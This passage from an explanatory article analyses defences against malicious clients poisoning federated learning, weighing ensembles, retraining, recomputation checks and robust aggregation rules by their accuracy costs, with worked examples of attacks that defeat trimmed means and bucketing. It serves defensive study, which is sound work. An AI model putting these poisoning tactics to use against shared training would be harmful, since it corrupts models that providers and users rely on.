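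The same arithmetic also works backwards, which makes ensembles unusually useful for the provider's problem. If the provider observes a lead of more than 2m votes, then the ensemble would have made the same prediction without the attack. Suppose it has 1,000 trusted test examples, assumes at most five malicious clients, and gets these results:

| Lead of the winning answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
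| More than 10 votes | 700 | 120 |
| 10 votes or fewer | 100 | 80 |

The observed accuracy is 80 percent. An attack could have changed only the 180 close votes, so without one the ensemble would have scored between 70 and 88 percent on these examples. Any attack has therefore lowered accuracy by at most 8 points. To calculate this, the provider has to assume a maximum number of malicious clients, but it doesn't need to know which clients they are.

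However, the bound applies to the accuracy the ensemble could have reached, not the accuracy of a single model trained on everybody's data. Cao and colleagues found that without an attack, a single model is more accurate than the ensemble, and that the ensemble becomes even less accurate as the number of groups increases. A group of five has only a twentieth of the data, so its model may be trained without any examples of a rare word or an unusual way of writing a seven.

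### Larger groups are harder to keep clean

The provider could try larger groups, since their models come closer to one trained on every client. But larger groups are also more likely to contain an attacker. The following figures are for 100 clients, five of them malicious, divided into groups at random.

| Clients per group | Number of groups | Clean groups in the worst case | Clean groups on average |
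|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 0.06 |

With groups of five, the provider can trust the median accuracy of the 20 models, because the five poisoned models are too few to push it outside the range of the clean ones. This gives a sound estimate of the accuracy five honest clients can achieve, but the provider wants to know what 100 can achieve. It could extrapolate from groups of 5, 10 and 20, though only with groups of five are most of the models guaranteed to be clean.

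The provider also cannot assume that a group with low accuracy contains an attacker. A group of five may have low accuracy because two of its members write in a dialect, or because it has half as much data as another group. If such differences alone make the group models' accuracy range from 68 to 76 percent, a model that an attacker has lowered from 75 to 70 percent will not stand out.

Training an ensemble does not have to mean more work for the clients. Each client helps train only one model, and in the MNIST experiment a group's model needed fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for the single model. With the same amount of work for the clients, certified accuracy with unevenly divided data was 73 percent, close to the 74 percent possible with longer training.

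Using the ensemble takes more computation and storage than using a single model, because every prediction requires all 500 models. At 10 megabytes each, the size of the models in the BaFFLe experiments, they would take up 5 gigabytes on a phone. Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel. This may be practical on a hospital's server but seems unlikely to suit a phone's keyboard app.

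The number of groups must also exceed twice the number of malicious clients, or the ensemble provides no guarantee. In the earlier example with 3,550 malicious phones among 35.5 million, the provider would need at least 7,101 models, one for each group. An attacker who can register fake clients can raise that number.

Cao and colleagues also tried overlapping groups, each picked at random from all the clients. If five of 100 clients are malicious, about 23 percent of all possible groups of five contain an attacker. This version can tolerate more attackers in principle, but the server can train models on only a sample of the possible groups and must estimate how the rest would vote. With 20 models on CIFAR-10, the estimate was too imprecise to certify any prediction against even one malicious client.

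### Leaving out one client at a time

Instead of dividing the clients, the provider could train once with everyone and once without a particular client. The difference in accuracy measures that client's value, and a negative value suggests the client does harm. The provider would not have to decide beforehand which clients look suspicious.

Random variation between runs makes this impractical for small accuracy losses. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and together lower accuracy by 5 points, an average of 0.25 points each. If clean runs vary by half a point, as in the earlier illustration, the provider would need 63 runs with a client and 63 without it to detect a 0.25-point difference four times out of five. Testing all 100 clients would take 6,363 runs.

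The effects of individual clients may not add up either. If ten malicious clients are enough to do all the damage and the attacker has 20, leaving out any one of them changes nothing, and each appears harmless. Shapley values, from game theory, address this by averaging a client's effect over every possible set of other clients. With 100 clients there are 2⁹⁹ such sets for each client, so researchers use a sample of them, but they still have to train or approximate a model for each sampled set. As with Zeno's scores, an honest client may also score poorly if the test data contain nothing like its own.

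### Retraining without the suspects

If a detector has already flagged some clients, the provider can exclude them all at once and train again. FedRecover tries to make this cheaper by reusing the first run. During the original training, the server saves every client's update and every version of the shared model. It then repeats the training without the flagged clients, and in most rounds estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

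estimated update = saved update + H × (recovered model − original model).

As in FLDetector, H describes how an update changes when the model changes. Suppose a client sent +0.20 when a parameter was 1.5, and the parameter is 1.2 in the repeated training. If H is −0.5, the server estimates that the client would now send 0.20 + (−0.5) × (−0.3) = +0.35. The estimated update is larger because the parameter is further from the value that suits the client's data.

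Errors in these estimates build up, so the server asks the clients for real updates in the first rounds, at regular intervals after that, and at the end. It also asks for a real update whenever an estimate looks implausibly large.

Khan and colleagues found that this works on easy tasks. On MNIST, an attack had lowered accuracy from 92 to 80 percent, and FedRecover brought it back to 91. But recovery fell 11 points short on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR10. On these two datasets, FedRecover did not fully restore accuracy even when the original run had no attack, so the estimates must be causing much of the shortfall. Another passage in the paper gives the FEMNIST shortfall as 8 points rather than 11, with accuracy of 74 percent after recovery and 82 percent without an attack.

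Retraining from scratch with only the honest clients did at least as well as FedRecover for the same amount of communication. With about 40 rounds of real client updates, retraining reached roughly 80 percent accuracy and FedRecover roughly 76 percent. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a faster training method, both recovered completely. FedRecover also needs a lot of storage, about 200 gigabytes for one MNIST experiment with 100 clients.

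A recovered model's accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of the attainable accuracy. In the FEMNIST experiment where the recovered model reached 74 percent, the attacked model had scored 66. A provider comparing the two would put the accuracy loss at 8 points, half the true 16. If the attack had lowered accuracy by only 5 points, the attacked model would have scored 77 percent, higher than the recovered model's 74, and the provider might have decided that the flagged clients were innocent.

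Both methods also assume that the provider has correctly identified the malicious clients. Khan and colleagues tested FedRecover with a detector that missed 30 percent of the malicious clients and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the honest ones. With 60 malicious clients among 300, these errors left 18 attackers in the training and removed 72 honest clients. Accuracy after recovery was 67 percent, about the same as under the attack. When both error rates were 50 percent, every client had lower accuracy than the attacked model's overall accuracy.

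The provider could check its suspicions by retraining twice, leaving out 20 suspects in one run and 20 randomly chosen clients in the other. If accuracy varies by half a point between runs, the provider would usually notice if the first model was at least 2 points better, so it could confirm that the suspects caused a loss of 5 points. It still could not be sure that they were malicious, because removing honest clients with unusual images also raised overall accuracy in the skin-lesion experiment described earlier.

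### Training on data that others can check

The comparison becomes less important when the training data are not private. In open training over the internet, volunteers or paid contributors supply computing power, and the organiser can give them public data to train on. The organiser could in principle measure the attainable accuracy by doing all the training itself, but it lacks the computers to do so, which is why it needs contributors.

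Gauntlet, a system described by Joel Lidin and colleagues in 2025, scores each contribution by measuring the model's loss on known data before and after applying it. The system trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on a network that anyone could join, and paid contributors in cryptocurrency according to their scores. This method resembles the tests on trusted data described earlier, except that an organiser who chose the training data can easily find a representative sample. The scores still measure the effect of one contribution at a time, so they can miss small harms that build up.

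The organiser can also repeat some of the work and see whether it gets the same result. Prime Intellect used this kind of check in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter language model. Untrusted contributors generated the text the model learned from, and the system recomputed some of the model's internal values to verify that the contributors had used the right model.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies recomputation to training itself. A company pays a contractor to adapt an existing model to a known dataset by a fixed procedure. The contractor saves the model at regular intervals and commits to these records so that it cannot change them later. A random draw, held only after this commitment, decides which intervals a committee will repeat.

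Honest repetitions do not match exactly, because different chips round and add numbers in different orders. Su and colleagues ran the same training honestly on several kinds of chip, measured how far the gradients differed, and set a limit just above that. With fixed training settings, fewer than 0.5 percent of honest results exceeded it. The check caught every contractor in their tests that skipped data, reused old updates, calculated with less precision or altered the data. Attackers who deliberately stayed within the limit could not change the model's behaviour in the way they wanted. The whole system added 14.3 percent to the computation required, not counting the initial measurements.

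Sampling works especially well against an attack that does a little damage in each of many intervals. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals, the committee repeats 20 of them, and any tampering in a repeated interval exceeds the limit.

| Intervals with tampering | Chance that the committee repeats at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

An attacker that does a little harm in every round is hard to catch by comparing accuracies, but here each interval it tampers with could expose it. Tampering small enough to stay within the limit would still pass. Su and colleagues tested whether such changes could alter chosen predictions, but not whether they could add up to a general loss of accuracy.

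Recomputing the training steps verifies that the contractor followed the procedure, and it doesn't require knowing the attainable accuracy. If every step is correct, the model is the one that honest training on those data would have produced, whether its accuracy is 80 or 85 percent.

The method requires the checker to have the data, and Su and colleagues offer no privacy for the parts the committee repeats. A phone's owner could not accept that for private messages. Google's newer design uses encrypted uploads and gives some assurance about the procedure without exposing the messages, but if a malicious phone supplies false text, the model will be worse even if every calculation is correct.

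## How should a provider choose a defence whose benefit it cannot see?

A provider that can neither identify malicious clients nor measure the damage they do can still limit how far any one client moves the model. Norm limits, medians, trimmed means and bucketing all do this without trusted data. But they also change what honest clients contribute, so they can lower accuracy when nobody is attacking, and a provider that trains only once cannot measure that loss either.

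### Limiting every client's influence

Suppose eight honest clients update a one-parameter model. Six send 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the other two, whose owners write in a dialect, send 1.0 each. The average is 0.40, and a good defence should produce a result close to it.

A norm limit, the norm bounding described earlier, caps the length of each update at a threshold τ before averaging. Client i's update uᵢ becomes

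uᵢ × min(1, τ / ‖uᵢ‖).

With τ = 0.5, both dialect updates shrink to 0.5 and the average falls to 0.28.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses the median and the trimmed mean, which treat each parameter separately. The median here is 0.25, halfway between the fourth and fifth values. If v₁ to vₙ are the clients' values in increasing order, and the server drops m from each end, the trimmed mean is

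(vₘ₊₁ + … + vₙ₋ₘ) / (n − 2m).

With m = 1, the server drops one 0.1 and one 1.0 and gets 0.35.

The paper's guarantees assume that all clients draw their data from one distribution, so that honest values cluster around the average. When the distributions differ, the median can be far from the average. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, slightly more than half of the clients send +1 and the rest send −1, so the average is close to 0 but the median is +1.

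Their remedy is bucketing. The server shuffles the clients, puts them into groups of s, averages each group, and applies a robust rule such as the median to the group averages. A dialect update then raises the average of its whole group, so it is more likely to affect the median. With groups of two, the result depends on the shuffle, but it averages 0.38 over all possible groupings of the eight clients.

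The table adds two attacks. In the first, an attacker controls one of the dialect clients and sends −10. In the second, the attacker controls both and sends −10 from each.

| Rule | No attack | One client sends −10 | Two clients send −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest clients only | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Plain averaging | 0.40 | −0.98 | −2.35 |
| Norm limit (τ = 0.5) | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
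| Trimmed mean (m = 1) | 0.35 | 0.20 | −1.52 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Bucketing (s = 2), then median | 0.38 | 0.20 | −1.99 |

Of these rules, the median is furthest from the honest average when nobody attacks and closest to it when two clients do. The trimmed mean fails against two attackers because it drops only one of their values. Bucketing fails because the two attackers usually land in different groups and corrupt two of the four. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing inputs into groups of s divides the variance of the honest inputs by s but can also multiply the malicious share by s. Here that share rises from a quarter to a half, which is too high for any aggregation rule to tolerate.

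Honest updates usually get shorter as training progresses, so a sensible threshold for a norm limit has to change too. TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning*, a guide to Google's federated learning software, recommends a threshold that adapts so that about 80 percent of updates fall below it. The guide reports that the exact percentage matters little if engineers tune the step sizes well. But if more than 20 percent of clients send enormous updates, the threshold will keep rising and stop protecting the model.

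The server also has to limit each client's weight, because a client can exaggerate how many examples it has. If seven honest clients have 100 examples each and an attacker claims 9,300, the attacker gets 93 percent of the weight, and a limit on the update's length does little good. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend capping the size of each client's dataset, which they found to be effective against false data while adding little overhead.

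Norm limits can work alongside secure aggregation, as in TensorFlow's *tff.learning.secure_aggregator*. The client's software then has to shorten each update before sending it. An attacker who controls that software could skip this step, so the limit is more reliable against false data and accidental faults than against false updates. A median or trimmed mean needs the individual values, which secure aggregation hides.

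### What a defence costs when nobody attacks

In the CIFAR10 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues described earlier, when there was no attack, the median lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, Bulyan by 5.5 and Multi-Krum by 0.4, while a norm limit did not lower it. Krum reached only 46.9 percent, compared with 86.6 for plain averaging. A provider that chose Krum would lose almost 40 points of accuracy to its own defence, far more than most attackers could make a phone service lose.

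Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, give accuracies without an attack for five combinations of dataset and model.

| Task | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, AlexNet model | 67.7% | 67.6% | 65.5% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR10, VGG11 model | 75.5% | 75.4% | 73.2% | 59.6% |
| MNIST | 96.2% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 88.6% |
| Purchase | 92.0% | 91.9% | 87.4% | 62.1% |
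| FEMNIST | 86.7% | 86.6% | 77.1% | 69.3% |

The median is 2 to 5 points below the trimmed mean on the first four tasks and almost 10 points below it on FEMNIST, the only task where each client holds a different person's handwriting. On the other four, the clients have similar data.

The trimmed mean may look better in these comparisons than it would in use. Both papers set m to the number of malicious clients. If they did the same in the runs without an attack, m was zero and the trimmed mean was just the average. A real provider doesn't know how many clients are malicious and has to trim some values to get any protection.

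A defence can also reduce accuracy mainly for a few users. In the experiment with rare digits described earlier, where no attacker was present, the median scored 18 points below averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that a model with less than 90 percent accuracy on these data has learned only the two or three most common digits. Bucketing in pairs raised the median's accuracy from 80.4 to 95.6 percent, the geometric median's from 82.6 to 97.3 and Krum's from 89.9 to 93.3.

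A provider that used only the median and scored 84.2 percent on CIFAR10 would not know that averaging would have reached 86.6 percent. If it suspected the score was too low, it might blame an attacker and adopt a stricter rule, which could lower accuracy further.

### When is the cost worth paying?

Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by c points whether or not anyone attacks. An attack would lower accuracy by a points under plain averaging, and by a further r points under the defence. If p is the probability of an attack, the defence gives higher accuracy on average when

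p > c / (a − r).

On CIFAR10, the median lowered accuracy by 2.4 points without an attack, and false updates from a nominal 0.01 percent of clients lowered it by 3.7 points under averaging. If the median's accuracy stays at 84.2 percent under attack, r is zero and the break-even probability is 2.4/3.7, or 65 percent. The provider should use the median only if it thinks an attack is more likely than that.

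The next table repeats the calculation for other defences and stronger attacks. It uses the accuracy each defence loses on CIFAR10 without an attack, and again assumes that the defence loses no more under attack.

| Defence | Cost without attack (points) | Break-even if the attack costs 3.7 points | 10 points | 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | 0 | Any probability | Any probability | Any probability |
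| Multi-Krum | 0.4 | 11% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Median | 2.4 | 65% | 24% | 5% |
| Bulyan | 5.5 | Never worthwhile | 55% | 11% |
| Krum | 39.7 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 79% |

Assuming that r is zero favours the defences. Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked norm limits, trimmed means and Multi-Krum, but not the median. If the median lost one more point under attack, its break-even probability in the first case would rise from 65 to 89 percent. The calculation also assumes that the defence doesn't affect whether the attacker attacks, although a stronger defence might make an attack less likely. The last column exaggerates the benefit, because a provider would notice a loss of 50 points and return to an earlier model.

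The 3.7 points are uncertain because, as discussed earlier, they may be the accuracy the model still had to gain when a single huge update destroyed it. If so, a provider that didn't keep earlier versions of the model would lose far more, and the median would be worth using even if an attack were much less likely.

A norm limit that does not lower accuracy when there is no attack is worth using however unlikely an attack is, as long as it helps at all. But an experiment cannot show that the limit lowers accuracy by exactly zero, because the published accuracies are rounded to a tenth of a point and the same training can vary by more than that from run to run. If the chance of an attack is 1 percent, protection against a loss of 3.7 points saves 0.037 points on average, so a drop of 0.04 points caused by the limit itself would cancel the benefit and be too small to measure.

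Faulty clients strengthen the case for norm limits, since they are probably much more common than attackers. TensorFlow describes its standard robust aggregator, which discards extremely large updates and scales down other large ones, as protection against corrupted data and outliers. A provider that counts software bugs in p may get a figure well above 1 percent.

### Comparing two rules directly

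The provider chooses the aggregation rule, so it can train once with averaging and once with the median, then keep the better model without knowing whether there was an attack. In the CIFAR10 example, averaging would be 2.4 points more accurate if nobody attacked. If the attack took place in both runs, the median would be 1.3 points more accurate (84.2 against 82.9).

Random variation would rarely lead the provider to choose the worse rule. If accuracy varies by half a point between runs, the better rule would score higher about 97 percent of the time, even when its true advantage is only 1.3 points.

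Still, the provider can choose the better defence and not discover that it has lost accuracy. If the attack lowered averaging's accuracy by 2 points instead of 3.7, averaging would score 84.6 percent and the median 84.2. The provider would rightly choose averaging but still be 2 points below what it could have reached. The attacker could also stay inactive during the comparison and begin after the provider had chosen averaging. On phones, each comparison might take two runs of more than a month, or one run with the phones split into two groups.

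### How many attackers should the provider plan for?

Trimmed means, Krum and several other rules need an estimate of the number of malicious clients. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, examine what happens when this estimate, f̂, differs from the true number, f. They measure a rule's quality by a coefficient κ, which is the smallest number for which

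(distance from the rule's output to the honest average)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of honest updates from that average)

holds for every set of updates.

If f̂ is smaller than f, there may be no such number. A trimmed mean set for one attacker keeps a second attacker's value, however large it is, as the earlier table showed. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that the loss can then grow without limit during training.

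If f̂ is at least f, they prove that no rule that tolerates f̂ attackers can guarantee a coefficient below

f̂ / (n − f − f̂),

and that some rule achieves at most 84 times this value. The error therefore grows with the number of attackers the provider plans for, even if none exist.

For example, suppose 100 clients are all honest, and ten send −1 while the other 90 send 0. A rule that tolerates ten attackers must return exactly 0, because the ten might be malicious and the other 90 agree perfectly. The right answer is the mean of all 100 updates, −0.1. The squared error is therefore 0.01, and the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean is 0.09. Dividing the first by the second gives a coefficient of 10/90, or about 0.11.

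The table gives the lower limit on κ for 100 clients.

| Attackers planned for | None present | 10 present | 20 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | No guarantee |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The median has no setting for the number of attackers. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) studies robust rules when every client is honest. For the median of 100 clients, the coefficient is 49/51, or 0.96, which is also the minimum for a rule that plans for 49 attackers. A provider that chooses the median is therefore preparing for almost the largest attack possible.

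Chen, Zhang and Huang also tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The malicious clients sent random noise.

| Attackers planned for | None present, similar data | None present, very different data | 4 present, similar data | 4 present, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
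| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

With uneven client data, planning for three attackers when there were four left the model's accuracy at or near that of random guessing. Planning for seven when there were none lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with similar client data and by 22.2 points with uneven data. A provider would notice the first mistake, at least against an attack this crude, and could raise its estimate and retrain. It would probably miss the 2.4-point loss, and it might blame even the 22.2-point loss on the uneven data.

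Because phones are selected at random, the provider must plan for more attackers per round than the average. Suppose 1 percent of phones are malicious and each round uses 25. A round then contains 0.25 malicious phones on average, but about 26 rounds in 1,000 contain two or more, and about 2 in 1,000 contain three or more. For the trimmed mean to withstand the attackers in nearly every round, the provider would have to set m to 3. It would then discard the three largest and three smallest of the 25 values for each parameter, even though most rounds contain no attacker.

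### How researchers test defences

A provider that cannot measure a defence's benefit in its own system has to rely on published tests. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found six common pitfalls.

| Pitfall | How common | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% of papers used MNIST | The model may resist attack because the task is simple |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% | Malicious updates stand out more than they would in practice |
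| Slow training algorithms | About 40% | The attacker gets more rounds in which to do damage |
| Limited settings | Only 24% tested the cross-device setting | The defence may be too slow, or need records that phones don't leave |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | A stronger attack might defeat the defence |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% reported results for individual clients | Some clients or classes may do much worse than the average |

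Of these problems, slow training makes attacks look more damaging, while easy datasets and simple attacks make defences look better. Khan and colleagues recommend tasks of varying difficulty, including language tasks, and attacks designed against the defence being tested.

Old attacks can be stronger than they look. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* adjusted two well-known attacks to the wider spread of honest updates that varied data produces. The adjusted attacks often did more damage than newer attacks designed for such data, and could make existing defences much less effective.

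None of the six pitfalls concerns accuracy without an attack, which matters just as much to a provider that may never be attacked. *Can Quantum Federated Learning Withstand Circuit-Level Backdoors?* (2026) warns that some defences look stable under attack only because their accuracy was already low. Suppose an attack lowers one rule's accuracy from 47 to 46 percent and another's from 87 to 83. The first rule loses less, but its model is 37 points less accurate. A provider should therefore compare the final accuracies as well as the losses.

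In their review, Nguyen and colleagues judge defences by accuracy both with and without an attack. SparseFed greatly reduces the success of attacks but lowers accuracy by 1 to 3 points when there is none. They also found a defence with strong accuracy under attack whose paper doesn't report how accurate the model is without one, so readers can't tell how much the defence itself lowers accuracy.

A test without an attack is informative only if its clients resemble the provider's own. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that its defence, CRAFT, closely matches plain averaging on three datasets when all clients are honest. But the clients in that test had similar data, the condition under which Chen, Zhang and Huang found that excessive caution reduced accuracy least. CRAFT might reduce accuracy much more when clients'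 data varies.

### What the software offers

Besides the nine industrial platforms described earlier, Chen and colleagues surveyed five from universities and research groups. The survey lists protection against poisoning for only three of the 14. IBM FL offers Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the academic platform Flower offer both Krum and Bulyan. Krum is the defence the survey lists most often, although it sacrificed by far the most accuracy of the rules in the CIFAR10 break-even table.

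The survey understates what some platforms provide. It lists nothing for TensorFlow Federated, but that platform's robust aggregator applies a norm limit by default. Flower's documentation also lists the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. Of the 14 platforms, 12 offer differential privacy, which usually requires a limit on each client's contribution before the server adds noise. A provider that turns on differential privacy may therefore also get a norm limit.

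Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that averaging was the only aggregation rule used in practical applications. Chen and colleagues attribute the low adoption of stronger defences to their complexity and the extra computation and infrastructure they need. In a round with 6,500 phones, Multi-Krum would have to compare about 21 million pairs of updates, while a norm limit only requires measuring the length of each of the 6,500 updates.

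### Sensible economy or unmeasured risk?

Providers may be right to prefer simple rules. In the simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues, a norm limit kept the loss of accuracy below 1 point at the shares of malicious phones they consider realistic. More elaborate rules could therefore recover less than 1 point, and only if an attack took place. A provider that put the chance of the CIFAR10 attack at 1 percent and chose the median over averaging would give up 2.4 points to gain 0.037 on average.

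These figures are less reassuring if one doubts the inputs. The 1 percent is a guess, and the losses come from simulations using other people's data. If a provider has underestimated either and the loss is only a few points, experience will not reveal the mistake.

This doubt justifies a norm limit more clearly than it justifies the median or a heavily trimmed mean, which reduce accuracy more. Plain averaging puts no limit on the damage an attacker can do. A norm limit does, and in the CIFAR10 comparison it reduced accuracy too little to measure. The median and the heavily trimmed mean protect against a possible hidden loss, but they are certain to lose some accuracy themselves. That loss may also be hidden, and it grows with the differences between clients.

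The balance may differ for a small group of institutions, where one member's software fault can affect every round. With ten hospitals, the provider might reasonably plan for one faulty member, which puts the lower limit on κ at 1/9, or about 0.11, when all ten are sound. The provider can also train twice, once with averaging and once with a trimmed mean, because ten hospitals can repeat a run more easily than millions of phones.
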